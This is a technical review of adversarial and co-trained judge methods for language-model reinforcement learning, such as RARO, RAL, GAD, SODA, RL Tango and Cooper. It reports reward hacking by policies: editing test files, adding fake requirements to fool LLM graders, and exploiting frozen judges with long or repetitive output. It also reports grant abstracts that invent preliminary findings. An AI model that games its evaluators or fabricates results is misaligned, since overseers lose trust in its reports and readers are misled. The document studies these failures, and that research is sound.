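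Judge size mattered most on Countdown-Code. Smaller judges stopped helping or made the policy worse as training went on. The 14-billion-parameter judge came close to the checker, and the 32-billion-parameter judge, nearly 19 times as large as the policy it trained, caught up with the checker after about 4,000 steps. Developers can discard the judge after training, but they need the compute to run it until then.

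On SMILES, RAL clearly outperformed the checker, probably because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. If all eight formulas for ethanol are wrong, a checker gives them all zero, but a judge might still score C2H5O, which is one hydrogen short, above C9H2. More groups did have usable reward differences under RAL. An optimal discriminator would give both wrong formulas 0, since neither appears as a reference for ethanol, so the advantage comes from the judge's imperfect fit to its data.

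The model fine-tuned on the references counted atoms correctly 94.5% of the time, far more often than either of the other policies. Counting atoms apparently requires little written reasoning, so a developer who wanted a model for this task would not need reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model got almost no multiplication problems right, but it had to write the product without any working, whereas the other policies could reason first.

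### How much checking was left

RARO and RAL trained without a checker, but a program had computed or checked their references before training began, unlike ordinary human answers, which vary in quality. For multiplication, a program computed the exact products. For Countdown-Code, GPT-5.5 wrote the references, and *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* reports that a program then removed every solution that broke a rule or failed the test.

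The judges also received hints about what to look for. The prompt for RAL's multiplication judge described the references as exact products. In Countdown-Code, the prompt listed the rules of a valid solution: use each number once, use only the four operations and reach the target. It also stated whether the policy had edited the test file. No reference involved an edited file, so the judge could immediately recognize an answer that did as the policy's. This helps to explain why RAL's policy rarely cheated. The RAL paper also notes that the VARL experiment, unlike its own, first trained the policy on examples of cheating. A discriminator that had to learn what to look for from examples, without these hints, might have done worse.

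For questions with one right answer, references contain nearly all the information that a checker would provide. The optimal discriminator gives every wrong answer a score of 0, which under GRPO has the same effect as a checker's verdicts. A developer with these references could write a one-line checker that compares the policy's answer with the reference.

A judge could do well on such a task by memorising the references. Training went through the 20,000 multiplication problems about 19 times, which was enough for the judge to do this, and the policy would have learned just as much from a judge that had memorised the products as from one that could check them. The judge's scores tended to fall as wrong answers got further from the true product, and more so for larger judges, which suggests that it also learned something about the size of the products.

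Countdown-Code is better evidence that a judge can learn a rule, because a puzzle can have several solutions and the judge trains on only one of them. A judge that had merely memorised the references would reject the others. With the 32-billion-parameter judge, the policy solved 87.8% of new puzzles, so the judge must have accepted many solutions it had never seen. But it may have been able to do this before training. The RAL team did not compare the co-trained judge with a frozen one of the same size on any of the three tasks, so it isn't clear how much co-training added to what a large model can already check.

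The RAL paper also reports each model's best accuracy on the evaluation problems at any point in training. This favours RAL, which trained for longer than the baselines and so had more chances of a lucky result. That could account for leads of one or two points, but not for the 14-point lead on SMILES. The RARO paper avoids this problem by using one set of problems to choose a version of the model and another to measure its accuracy.

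### Poems

RARO's third test used about 40,000 English poems. GPT-5 wrote a short prompt for each poem, and the original poem served as the reference. GPT-5 also graded the results. It chose the 7-billion-parameter policy's poem over the human one 25.0% of the time after RARO training, compared with 1.2% before training and 5.9% after fine-tuning on the poems. The rate after RARO training rose with model size, from 7.8% for the smallest model.

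GPT-5's preference is weak evidence that the poems were good, because Liu and colleagues found that a policy trained against one language-model judge can learn tricks that also work on other judges. Their policy tried to redefine the user's request by adding requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to mistake these for the user's own. RARO's policy may not have learned a similar trick, but no human readers graded its poems.

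The judge seems to have learned less about poems than about maths. Selecting answers by tournament added more than 10 points on DeepMath at the largest size, but left the poetry win rate at 25.0%. In the example in *Escaping the Verifier*, the judge reasons barely coherently about two poems on death and the Titanic, and describes one as an "abstractus timeframe-filled poem".

Training was also less stable. The rewards of the policy and the judge oscillated. The policy's score on held-out prompts also oscillated, but rose overall. The RARO team compares this to GANs, whose discriminators can fixate on passing quirks of the generator. It also suggests a more benign explanation, that there are many good ways to write a poem and the judge's preference may move between them. The tie reward may have contributed as well. For poetry it was 0.5, no more than the judge could expect from guessing, so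 the judge gained nothing by choosing a tie when it was unsure.

### Oysters under a frozen judge

RAL's first open-ended task was to write a plausible abstract for a research paper. The prompt was always the same and named no subject, but all 5,000 references came from medicine and biology, so the policy could learn the subject only from the judge's scores. Using a single prompt also tested whether the policy could vary its answers to the same request. VARL's results on stories did not show whether a policy could do this.

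The team compared a co-trained judge with 14 billion parameters to a frozen one, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku had more help, since it saw a real abstract next to the generated one and was told in its prompt that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical. The policy received a reward of 1 if Haiku mistook its abstract for the real one and 0 otherwise.

The reward from Haiku rose steadily during training. By the end, 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a topic in environmental toxicology, not medicine. Their wording varied, but the two printed in the paper both describe 28 days of exposure and oysters with an average shell length of 57.2 mm. Both are full of measurements and statistical tests, and both earned the full reward. Haiku compared each generated abstract only with a real one, so it could not penalize an abstract for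 resembling other generated ones.

With the co-trained judge, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical by the end. Their variety, measured by the distance between numerical representations of the texts, fell at first and then recovered to about its starting level. The judge's accuracy and the policy's reward moved in a sawtooth pattern, as the policy repeatedly found features that fooled the judge and the judge then learned to recognize them.

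The two judges differed in more than whether they kept learning. Haiku was a different model that compared pairs and gave only 0 or 1, while the co-trained judge had trained on the references and scored single abstracts on a continuous scale. A fairer test would have frozen a copy of the co-trained judge partway through and continued training the policy against that copy. Still, the result fits the theory that a co-trained discriminator gives lower scores to whatever the policy overuses.

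### Grant proposals with invented results

For the last experiment, the RAL team used grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The policy, with 32 billion parameters, received the title of a funded project and wrote an abstract for the proposal. The judge had 235 billion parameters and trained on about 20,000 real pairs of title and abstract. Evaluators then saw a title with the real abstract and a generated one, and had to identify the generated one. The human evaluators all had or were working towards a doctorate in a biomedical field. The table shows how often the evaluators chose wrongly:

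| Writer of the abstract | Human experts | Average of five language models |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% ± 9 | 35% ± 8 |
| The same model before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% ± 9 | 1% ± 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% ± 8 | 1% ± 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% ± 7 | 0% ± 3 |

The experts could do no better than guess which abstracts were RAL's and which were real. The language models could still tell them apart in most cases, and the RAL paper suggests that they notice subtle differences that people miss. Abstracts from a model fine-tuned on the same references fooled the language models only 4% of the time, so adversarial training taught the policy much more about what real abstracts look like than fine-tuning did.

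The improvement with human experts is less certain. If the figure before training has a similar margin of error, the difference of 11 points is about 1.7 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold for significance. The experts' results also show that the test doesn't measure quality. An open 32-billion-parameter model without any special training scores better on grant abstracts than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, more likely because the stronger models have a recognisable style than because it writes better abstracts.

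The policy was given only a title, with no research to describe, yet it learned to report results. For a project on treating acute kidney injury with nanomedicine, it wrote that "our preliminary studies demonstrated that this nanomedicine significantly ameliorates" the condition in mice, and that the nanomedicine outperformed a named drug in clinical development. These studies did not exist, and the real project had tested particles of tellurium and caffeic acid, which the generated abstract doesn't mention. For a project on ageing bone marrow, the generated abstract included a claim to have discovered that a protein called Zfp335 is critical to young blood stem cells. Both abstracts fooled all five language models and most of the human experts.

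*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* cites hypotheses based on "purported preliminary findings" as one sign that the abstracts had become more coherent. The reward also encourages these hypotheses, because funded proposals usually report promising early data and an abstract without any is easier to recognise as generated. The judge can't check from the text whether the experiments took place. SPIN's model, by contrast, learned to be cautious about Southampton's commuters because its reference answer was cautious.

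In the multiplication task, an answer that matches the reference is correct. But a grant abstract can match the references in every respect that a judge can detect and still be false, and a judge that rewards resemblance to funded proposals doesn't reward quality beyond that resemblance. The experts only tried to spot the generated abstract. They didn't assess which project deserved funding or whether its experiments would work, so the results don't show that RAL made the policy better at planning research.

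The RAL team proposes giving the policy real research results to write about and showing the judge the same results. The judge could then learn to catch claims that the results don't support, if the real abstracts rarely make such claims.

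## How is a judge that keeps changing kept useful?

RARO's replay buffer and RAL's update gate were needed because every policy update changes the answers in the co-trained judge's next training batch. As the judge adjusts to them, the same answer may earn a high reward at one point and a low one a few updates later. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) call this the moving-target problem in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. The reward has to change to some extent, since otherwise co-training the judge would be no different from freezing it. But a judge that adjusts too much to the latest batch can forget what it had learned about earlier answers, and the policy is then trained on a reward that keeps changing direction.

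Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model (the student) to answer like a stronger one (the teacher), is a convenient setting for studying this problem. If the teacher's token probabilities are available, the student can be trained to match them directly, but companies that sell access to their strongest models often provide only text. In that case, developers usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. In an adversarial method, the student is the policy and the teacher's answers are the references.

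### Generative adversarial distillation

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The discriminator starts as a copy of the policy with an added output that gives a whole answer one score. For each prompt the policy writes eight answers, and the discriminator trains on each of them paired with the teacher's answer. Its loss for a pair is

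loss = log(1 + e^(policy's score − teacher's score))

This is R3GAN's relativistic loss applied to text. The discriminator's loss is 0.13 when the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher than the answer it is compared with, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. GRPO then uses the scores of the eight answers as their rewards.

Both models warm up for one pass through the data, then train against each other for two more. During the warm-up, the policy fine-tunes on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to tell those answers from the policy's. Skipping the policy's warm-up lowered a 7-billion-parameter policy's score from 50.8 to 49.7. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered it to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from plain fine-tuning.

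These scores come from GPT-4o, which graded each answer next to one of its own. Each score is the policy's share of the two grades, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o gives its own answer 8 out of 10, one point on this scale is worth about a third of a grade. On held-out chat prompts, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD. Its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. Because the untrained model was only 1.7 points behind the teacher, matching the teacher on this test is weak evidence that the two models are close. People who compared answers from three of the policies also preferred GAD, which won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every match-up.

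Chi and colleagues also compared a frozen judge with one that kept learning, which the RAL experiments did not do. They trained a discriminator on the output of the fine-tuned policy, froze it and continued training the policy against it. After about 300 steps, the policy was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. Both runs used the same kind of judge and the same teacher, so this is good evidence that continuing to train the judge prevented the collapse.

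It did not fully remove the preference for long answers. After training, the 14-billion-parameter policy averaged 439 tokens per answer on the chat test, compared with 322 before training and 329 for the teacher. A discriminator should be able to detect that difference easily. GPT-4o may also have favoured the longer answers, which would help to explain how the policy outscored the teacher it was trained to imitate. Chi and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint, the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with an acceptable answer length.

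Pairing a 3-billion-parameter policy with a larger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the policy's score from 48.9 to 47.8. RAL's results on Countdown-Code favoured a larger judge, but RAL used an update gate. Its judge also had to check arithmetic, which larger models do better, whereas a discriminator can recognise much of GPT-5-Chat's writing by its style.

### What the score converges to

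Ma and colleagues, mostly at Meta, worked out which score the pairwise loss rewards. Let t(y) be the probability that the teacher gives answer y, and n(y) its probability among the negatives, meaning the policy's answers on which the discriminator trains. Take two answers, A and B. The discriminator meets A from the teacher with B from the policy with probability t(A)n(B), and the reverse with probability t(B)n(A). The loss is lowest when the score gap reproduces these odds:

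score(A) − score(B) = log [t(A)n(B) / (t(B)n(A))]

All pairs of answers satisfy this at once if

score(y) = log(t(y) / n(y)) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect GRPO. The choice of negatives does matter, because the formula depends on n(y).

GAD takes all its negatives from the current policy. In Ma and colleagues' example, the teacher writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the policy does the opposite. The gap between the two answers' log ratios of teacher to policy probability is log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8), or 2.77. If one update moves the policy to 40% A and 60% B, the gap drops to 1.79, although the teacher and the two answers haven't changed.

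To remedy this, they take half of the negatives from a pool of recent policy answers. If recent policies wrote A and B equally often, the mixture contains 35% A and 65% B, and the gap is log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65), or 2.01. The same update would reduce the gap to 1.59, a jump of 0.42 instead of the 0.98 without the pool.

With only two kinds of answer, none of this would affect the policy, because GRPO computes the same advantages whether the gap is 2.77 or 2.01. Ma and colleagues note that the pool matters only where it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing, which takes at least three kinds of answer. They describe a policy that abruptly switches from invented answers to refusals. With some illustrative numbers:

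| | Correct | Invented | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Current policy | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Recent policies | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Score with current negatives only | 0.98 | 0.69 | −1.87 |
| Score with half from the pool | 0.98 | −1.18 | −1.32 |

Without the pool, an invented answer scores nearly as high as a correct one because the policy has stopped writing it. In a group with one answer of each kind, the invented answer's advantage is 0.59, so training brings it back. This is how a policy cycles through old tricks, as RARO's did without its replay buffer. With the pool, the invented answer's advantage is −0.64, so training discourages it.

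### What persistent negatives achieved

The pool must not become too old. If it stayed at half A and half B forever, the discriminator would still score A above B when the policy wrote A 90% of the time, already more often than the teacher does. Ma and colleagues therefore keep only the latest 4,096 comparisons, about 16 updates' worth, so a trick that the policy dropped a hundred updates ago is no longer in the pool. According to their theory, pooling makes the reward more accurate if it reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias from outdated answers.

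Each pooled comparison replaces a new one, so the method needs no more discriminator training than GAD. The policy still learns only from fresh answers. Ma and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model on GPT-5-Chat's answers and had three other language models grade the results on four sets of prompts. Training with the pool scored higher than GAD in all 24 combinations of model, grader and prompt set, by 1.0 to 2.0 points when averaged over the prompt sets. Ma and colleagues caution against counting these as 24 independent tests, since the prompts and the grading rubric overlap. Under one of the graders, the Qwen model averaged 48.1 before training, 48.7 after GAD and 49.9 with the pool, so the pool added more to the score than GAD alone did.

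To see whether the discriminator had become steadier, they tested it on fresh pairs just before each of 748 updates:

| | GAD | With the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over time | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Lowest accuracy | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Times below chance | 6 | 1 |

When the discriminator's accuracy falls below chance, it prefers the policy's answers to the teacher's more often than not, so its rewards may steer the policy away from the teacher. These figures come from a single run of each method, and successive measurements within a run are not independent, so six dips could be six separate failures or one long one. Each policy also wrote the answers used to test its discriminator, so a smoother record may partly reflect a policy that changed more smoothly. Neither game came near its theoretical end, since the discriminator could still pick out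 the teacher's answer about nine times in ten after training.

### Nearly equal scores within a group

A discriminator can reliably recognise the teacher's answers and still be of little use to GRPO, which needs scores that show which of the policy's eight answers is best. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the pairwise loss does nothing to preserve differences in score between the policy's answers. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 0 and two policy answers average −2. The discriminator's average loss is 0.127 if both score −2, and 0.181 if they score −1 and −3. For any given average score, the loss is lowest when all the policy's answers score the same.

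The two results are consistent. The optimal score, log(t/n), differs between answers, but calculating it requires knowing how often the teacher would give each answer. A real discriminator usually gets one teacher answer per prompt, so it has plenty of evidence that the teacher's answer is better than all eight and much less about how the eight compare.

In a full GAD run, Cui and colleagues found that the scores in about 8.5% of groups had a spread less than 15% as large as the overall spread. GRPO scales these tiny differences, including any noise, up to full-sized advantages. Sampling twice as many answers per prompt barely helped.

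The method keeps the adversary but changes its scores. During the discriminator's training, an extra loss sorts the scores in each group and pulls them towards the values expected from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then, before GRPO computes the advantages, the method standardises the scores and raises their magnitudes to the power 1.5, which widens the larger differences without changing the order. The two steps add about 0.1% to the training time.

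With a 3-billion-parameter policy, this raised the chat score from GAD's 48.44 to 50.19, as graded by a large Qwen model. On IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer obeys instructions, strict accuracy rose from 68.4% to 71.0%. The answers averaged 328 tokens, almost exactly the teacher's length, compared with 438 for GAD. (The GAD length is the same to the decimal as in Chi and colleagues' paper, so it may not come from the run that Cui and colleagues trained.)

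One objection is that the method requires the scores to be spread out whether or not the answers differ in quality, whereas RARO's judge could declare a tie. With this method, among 192,000 groups, the only ones with nearly equal scores consisted of eight identical answers. In every other group, the spread was at least 81% of the overall spread. It seems unlikely that eight differently worded answers were never about equally good. Cui and colleagues also show that the top answer is more likely to stay on top when they add noise to the advantages, but a wide gap withstands noise just as well when the scores are wrong.

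### SODA's fixed negatives

A developer could also do without a separate judge. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the policy answer every prompt once before training, and uses those answers as the negatives for the whole run. After a warm-up on the teacher's answers, the policy trains by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate judge. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the other, and here the preferred answer is always the teacher's. This is close to a single round of SPIN, except that the negatives date from before the warm-up.

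SODA trained a 7-billion-parameter policy in about 4 hours, against 40 for GAD on the same eight processors, and used 27% less memory, because it trains no discriminator and samples no answers during training. It matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of policy and test set, by 0.9 points on average. This difference in quality is less secure, since it could come from details of the evaluation. Chen, Wang and colleagues took GAD's scores from the original paper, which sampled answers at a temperature of 0.8, while SODA's answers always used the most probable token. They also averaged GPT-4o's grades over both orders of presentation.

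They also call GAD severely unstable, but support this mainly by citing the general difficulties of adversarial training. Chi and colleagues' own runs lasted thousands of steps without breaking down.

One of their experiments counts against the idea that negatives should be fresh. Replacing the snapshot with new policy answers at step 100 lowered a small Qwen model's score from 49.2 to 48.5, and doing so at step 200 lowered it to 47.8. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that by then the policy's answers are no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. DPO pushes down whatever it is given as a negative, so better negatives do more damage. The negatives did have to come from the policy itself, though, since using answers from another model family gave a score of 48.0.

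SODA therefore depends on a wide gap between teacher and policy. Chen, Wang and colleagues concede that it may fail for policies of around 72 billion parameters or more, whose first answers can rival the teacher's. SODA also learns only from texts that exist before preference training begins. That may be enough for chat, but perhaps not for learning to search, which RARO's policy did on Countdown.

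### A proof of convergence and its assumptions

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) offers a convergence theorem for developers who keep both players. A process reward model is a judge that scores each step of a solution. In the paper's game, a generator tries to slip an error into a correct step of a maths solution, and the judge must say whether the step is still correct. A program determines whether the step is correct by comparing it with a reference solution. The generator's reward is 1 for an error the judge misses, 0 for one it catches, and −1 if the step is still correct.

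Ordinary gradient steps can circle in such games, as they do in the Dirac-GAN. Juneja and colleagues use optimistic steps, which also take the previous gradient into account:

new position = old position − h · (2 · current gradient − previous gradient)

If the gradient is turning, an optimistic step extrapolates the turn, so each player partly anticipates the other's move. In the Dirac-GAN with h = 0.1, 100 optimistic steps reduce the distance to the equilibrium from 1 to 0.61, whereas ordinary steps increase it.

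The theorem assumes a KL penalty for both players and an entropy bonus, which rewards each for keeping its output varied. If this regularisation is strong enough, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. That condition is restrictive in a game that isn't zero-sum, because a penalty can give each player a single best reply without guaranteeing that their joint moves converge.

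Regularisation also moves the equilibrium. Suppose we penalise both players of the Dirac-GAN for moving away from their starting points, θ = 1 and ψ = 0. With a penalty strength of 0.1, θ settles at 0.01, close to the real value of 0. With a strength of 1, the players settle faster, but θ ends at 0.5, halfway between its starting point and the real value.

The theorem and practice differ most in what the players adjust. The proof treats each player as choosing its output probabilities directly, whereas training changes a network's weights. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an equilibrium in probabilities may not correspond to any weights that training can find, and they do not claim to have found an equilibrium. Their training also alternated between the players, five updates at a time, instead of updating both at once.

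The entropy bonus and optimistic steps still made the judge more useful. A 20-billion-parameter model guided by the trained judge reached 85.2% accuracy across three sets of problems. Accuracy fell to 80.9% when the judge was trained without the entropy bonus, 79.2% without optimistic steps, and 78.4% without either. These results don't show that training converged. The players had 8 or 13 billion parameters, and Juneja and colleagues say the dynamics of larger runs need further study.

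### Matching the technique to the failure

| Failure | Technique |
|---|---|
| One player starts too far ahead | Warm-up of both players (GAD), pauses in the judge's updates (RAL) |
| The judge forgets old tricks | Pool of recent answers (Ma and colleagues), replay buffer (RARO), errors from past generators (Juneja and colleagues) |
| The reward jumps between updates | Pool of recent answers, slowly averaged judge weights (RAL) |
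| Scores within a group are nearly equal | Bell-curve calibration (Cui and colleagues) |
| The players circle each other | Optimistic steps with regularisation, gradient penalties in image GANs |
| Adversarial training costs too much | One fixed set of negatives (SODA) |

All of these can make a judge steadier without making it more correct. Cui and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on Math500, a set of 500 maths problems that a program marks. Training with GAD had raised the policy's chat score from 41.9 to 46.1, but its maths accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.0%. The drop is small enough to be chance, but the improvement in chat clearly hadn't carried over to maths. Bell-curve calibration brought accuracy to 49.6%, so better-spaced scores may have helped. But only 3.4% of the training prompts involved maths, and even on those the discriminator learned which answer came from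 GPT-5-Chat, with no label to show whether either answer was right.

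## What changes when the judge is trained on checked answers?

Several methods supply the labels that GAD's discriminator lacked. A checker or a human expert labels the policy's answers, and training rewards the judge for matching these labels.

The judge is worth training only if it adds something the checker can't provide. RL Tango's judge, for example, marks the individual steps of a solution, and Kimi K2's judge also scores answers that no checker can mark.

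### RL Tango

*RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training a policy and training a judge, with three policy updates for every judge update. The policy started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on worked solutions, and the judge started as Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that is worse at maths. The judge reads a problem and the policy's solution without seeing the known answer. It marks each step as correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the whole solution.

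Only the final verdict earns the judge a reward for accuracy. It gets 1 if the verdict agrees with a rule that compares the policy's final answer to the known one, and 0 if it doesn't, plus up to 0.8 for keeping to the required format. The policy gets 1 or 0 from the same rule. It also gets a reward from the judge for each of its K steps, +1/K for a step marked correct and −1/K for one marked incorrect. Dividing by K stops the policy from earning more by cutting its solution into more steps. The algorithm computes separate advantages for the two rewards and combines them:

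advantage = (1 − α) · answer advantage + α · step advantage

With GRPO, α, the weight on the judge's marks, decays from 0.1 to 0.001. The marks count most early in training, when the policy is still exploring different approaches, and hardly at all later, when it might have learned to exploit them.

The untrained policy gets most problems wrong, so a judge that always answers "incorrect" is nearly always right. At first, the judge's reward quickly led it to give that answer every time. To correct this, each solution's weight in the judge's update is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions of its kind, right or wrong. In a batch with 16 right solutions and 144 wrong ones, the weights are proportional to 1/4 and 1/12, so a right solution counts three times as much as a wrong one, and the overall imbalance shrinks from 9:1 to 3:1. The judge also trained alone for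 40 steps before it began to score the policy.

After 200 policy updates, the policy averaged 46.1% on five sets of maths problems, compared with 37.0% for GRPO on the final answers alone. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar gains. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME doubled from 10% to 20%, but this is a difference of three problems out of 30, so the rise from 74.6% to 81.4% on Math500 is firmer evidence. The policy matched GRPO's 200-update result after 60 updates, although warming up and updating the judge took about 60 more.

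The judge also learned to find faulty steps, although it was never given labels for them. On ProcessBench, where the errors in solutions to maths problems are annotated, it averaged 43.9, against 32.6 for the standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. On the two hardest parts it beat a maths model with 72 billion parameters, but on school arithmetic it scored 53.1, far behind a competing 7-billion-parameter judge at 70.8. The judge isn't given the answer, so it has to work through the steps to predict whether the result is right, which is probably how it learned to assess them. But if the policy reaches the right number by bad reasoning, the judge loses reward for calling the solution incorrect.

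RL Tango tested each half of the method on a simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words, with 1.5-billion-parameter models. When the policy stayed fixed, the judge improved at first, then levelled off because it kept seeing the same kind of solution. When the judge stayed fixed, its inaccurate marks kept the policy from improving for the first 20 steps. The policy began to learn only as α fell, and it finished behind a policy trained with no judge at all. Because the fixed judge was a poor one, this result shows how much harm bad marks can do, not that a well-trained judge would have failed if frozen.

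### Cooper

In *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the judge is given the known answer and checks whether the policy's solution arrives at it. Hong and colleagues tested Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker, on solutions whose correctness was known. When it accepted a solution, it was right 96% of the time, but it accepted only 63% of the correct solutions because it often failed to find or read answers in unusual formats. A small language model accepted 99% of the correct solutions, but it also accepted more wrong ones than Math-Verify did.

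Cooper tries to combine the strengths of a rule and a learned judge. The policy's reward comes from a learned judge with 1.5 billion parameters, which can read unusual formats. At each step, the judge then trains on pairs of solutions. To make a pair, the rule picks a correct solution from the policy's latest answers, an assistant model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer, and the rule checks that the rewritten version fails. The judge learns to score the original higher, using the same pairwise loss as an ordinary reward model.

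The policy's own rejected solutions would have been easier to collect as negatives. But in the test of Math-Verify, 28% of the solutions it rejected were correct, so the judge would have learned to penalise right answers in odd formats. The rewritten solutions avoid most of that problem. However, if the policy finds a trick for fooling the judge, the pairs may not include it. The judge can then learn only indirectly that the trick is worthless, by learning to look for the right answer.

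When the judge was frozen, training collapsed. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy started at 54.6% on Math500. Around step 120, its accuracy fell abruptly from 58% to below 52% while its reward rose to nearly 1, and in the final results it solved 29.7%. On a set of olympiad problems, it fell from 20.2% to 1.4%. (The paper reports this policy's average over five test sets as 38.9%, but the five scores average 29.2%.) A Llama policy collapsed in the same way. When the judge kept learning, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy rose steadily.

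The judge's accuracy on a fixed set of solutions was 89.4% before co-training and stayed around 89.7% throughout the run. Hong and colleagues rightly take this as a sign of stability. But the frozen judge was also 89.4% accurate on those solutions, and the policy still learned to exploit it. The set contains no answers from the policy that was exploiting the judge, so accuracy on it can't show whether a judge is safe to train against.

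Cooper's advantage over the rule-based checker, Math-Verify, is small. The Qwen policy averaged 58.0% with Cooper and 57.5% when trained on Math-Verify's verdicts alone, and the gap was about the same for Llama. Co-training made the learned judge usable, but not much more useful than the checker it learned from. The judge also needs a known answer for every problem, so, like the checker, it can't be used on problems without one.

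### An adversarial reward and a correctness reward

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* trains its judge with both of the rewards that other methods use separately. The judge marks slices of the policy's reasoning, each around 320 tokens long, as sound or unsound. The policy's reward is the share of slices marked sound, plus 1 if its final answer is correct. The judge had 1.5 billion parameters, and the policy was a Qwen model with 7 billion. Before co-training, the judge learned the format from slices that OpenAI's o4-mini had marked.

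The judge's adversarial reward is the GAN objective, which rewards it for distinguishing reference slices from the policy's. Its correctness reward is the average agreement between its marks and the outcome, so the judge maximizes this reward by marking every slice sound when the final answer is right and unsound when it is wrong. This target is crude because a solution with nine sound slices and an error in the tenth ends in a wrong answer, and the judge then gets the most reward for marking all ten unsound. RL Tango avoids this by rewarding only the verdict on the whole solution, which leaves the judge free to mark each step sound or unsound.

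The paper tested the rewards separately with the Qwen policy. The table gives accuracy on the AIME in percent:

| Judge | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None, final answers only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| Frozen, without fine-tuning | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| Frozen, fine-tuned on o4-mini's marks | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Co-trained, correctness reward only | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Co-trained, adversarial reward only | 60.2 | 43.3 |
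| Co-trained, both rewards | 61.3 | 44.3 |

The full method added five points on the 2024 problems, 2.3 from using a frozen judge and 2.7 from continuing to train it. Unlike Cooper's frozen judge, this one did no damage, perhaps because the policy's reward still included the final answer and training lasted only 400 steps. The adversarial reward alone did slightly better than the correctness reward alone, but one point on a 30-problem contest is less than a third of a problem, so the order of the lower rows is uncertain.

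Learning to tell reference slices from generated ones probably didn't teach the judge more about errors than the outcomes did. Another explanation is that the adversarial reward trains the policy to copy the habits of whichever model wrote the references. A side experiment shows that this effect can be strong. The team trained the judge to tell Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek's and then co-trained it with the policy. Human experts could distinguish the policy's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before co-training and 55.9% afterwards, which is not far above chance. If the references come from a better reasoner, the policy may improve by imitating it, even if the judge never detects an error.

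The team also dropped the final answer from the policy's reward, leaving only the judge's marks, and had the policy write only the first three slices of each solution. The policy reached 57.7% on the 2024 AIME after 6 hours of training, compared with 56.3% after 16 hours for ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers. The paper suggests using this method for proofs, which have no final answer to check. But the judge had already learned from o4-mini's marks on maths solutions, and the test problems were also maths, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on other kinds of task.

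### When to start trusting the judge

When a judge and a policy are trained together, the untrained judge gives poor rewards, and those rewards shape the policy that the judge has to learn from. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a bootstrap problem. The paper studies it in agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as finding and buying a product in a simulated web shop. The shop reports success only at the end, so the agent isn't told which actions helped.

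In their method, called Self-Guide, a single model plays both roles. Before each action, it writes a short assessment of its progress and labels it positive, neutral or negative. The assessment is part of the text from which the model chooses its next action. It can also count as a reward:

reward = task reward + λ · sum of labels

where the labels are worth 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Nobody marks the assessments as right or wrong. The only outside information is the task reward, which reinforces the assessments that preceded success along with the actions.

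With λ at 1, the formula can reward a failed attempt more than a successful one. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent may take up to 50 actions. An agent that failed after 50 actions but rated each one favourably would receive a reward of 5, while one that succeeded in ten actions with equally favourable ratings would receive 2. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore change λ during training. It stays at 0 until training step 40, so that the model first learns to write assessments that help it act. It rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70, and returns towards 0 by step 80, so that the task reward alone shapes the final policy.

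They varied this schedule with a 1.7-billion-parameter model in the web shop:

| Use of the assessments | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 32.0 |
| Guiding actions only | 49.2 |
| Also as a reward, at full weight from the start | 39.7 |
| Also as a reward, from step 40 to the end | 53.2 |
| Also as a reward, from step 40, then withdrawn | 56.3 |

Using the assessments as a reward too early lowered the score by almost ten points compared with never using them as a reward. Starting at step 15 or 25 was also worse than starting at step 40. Most of the gain over ordinary GRPO came from having the model write an assessment before it acted, which would help even if the assessment were never used as a reward.

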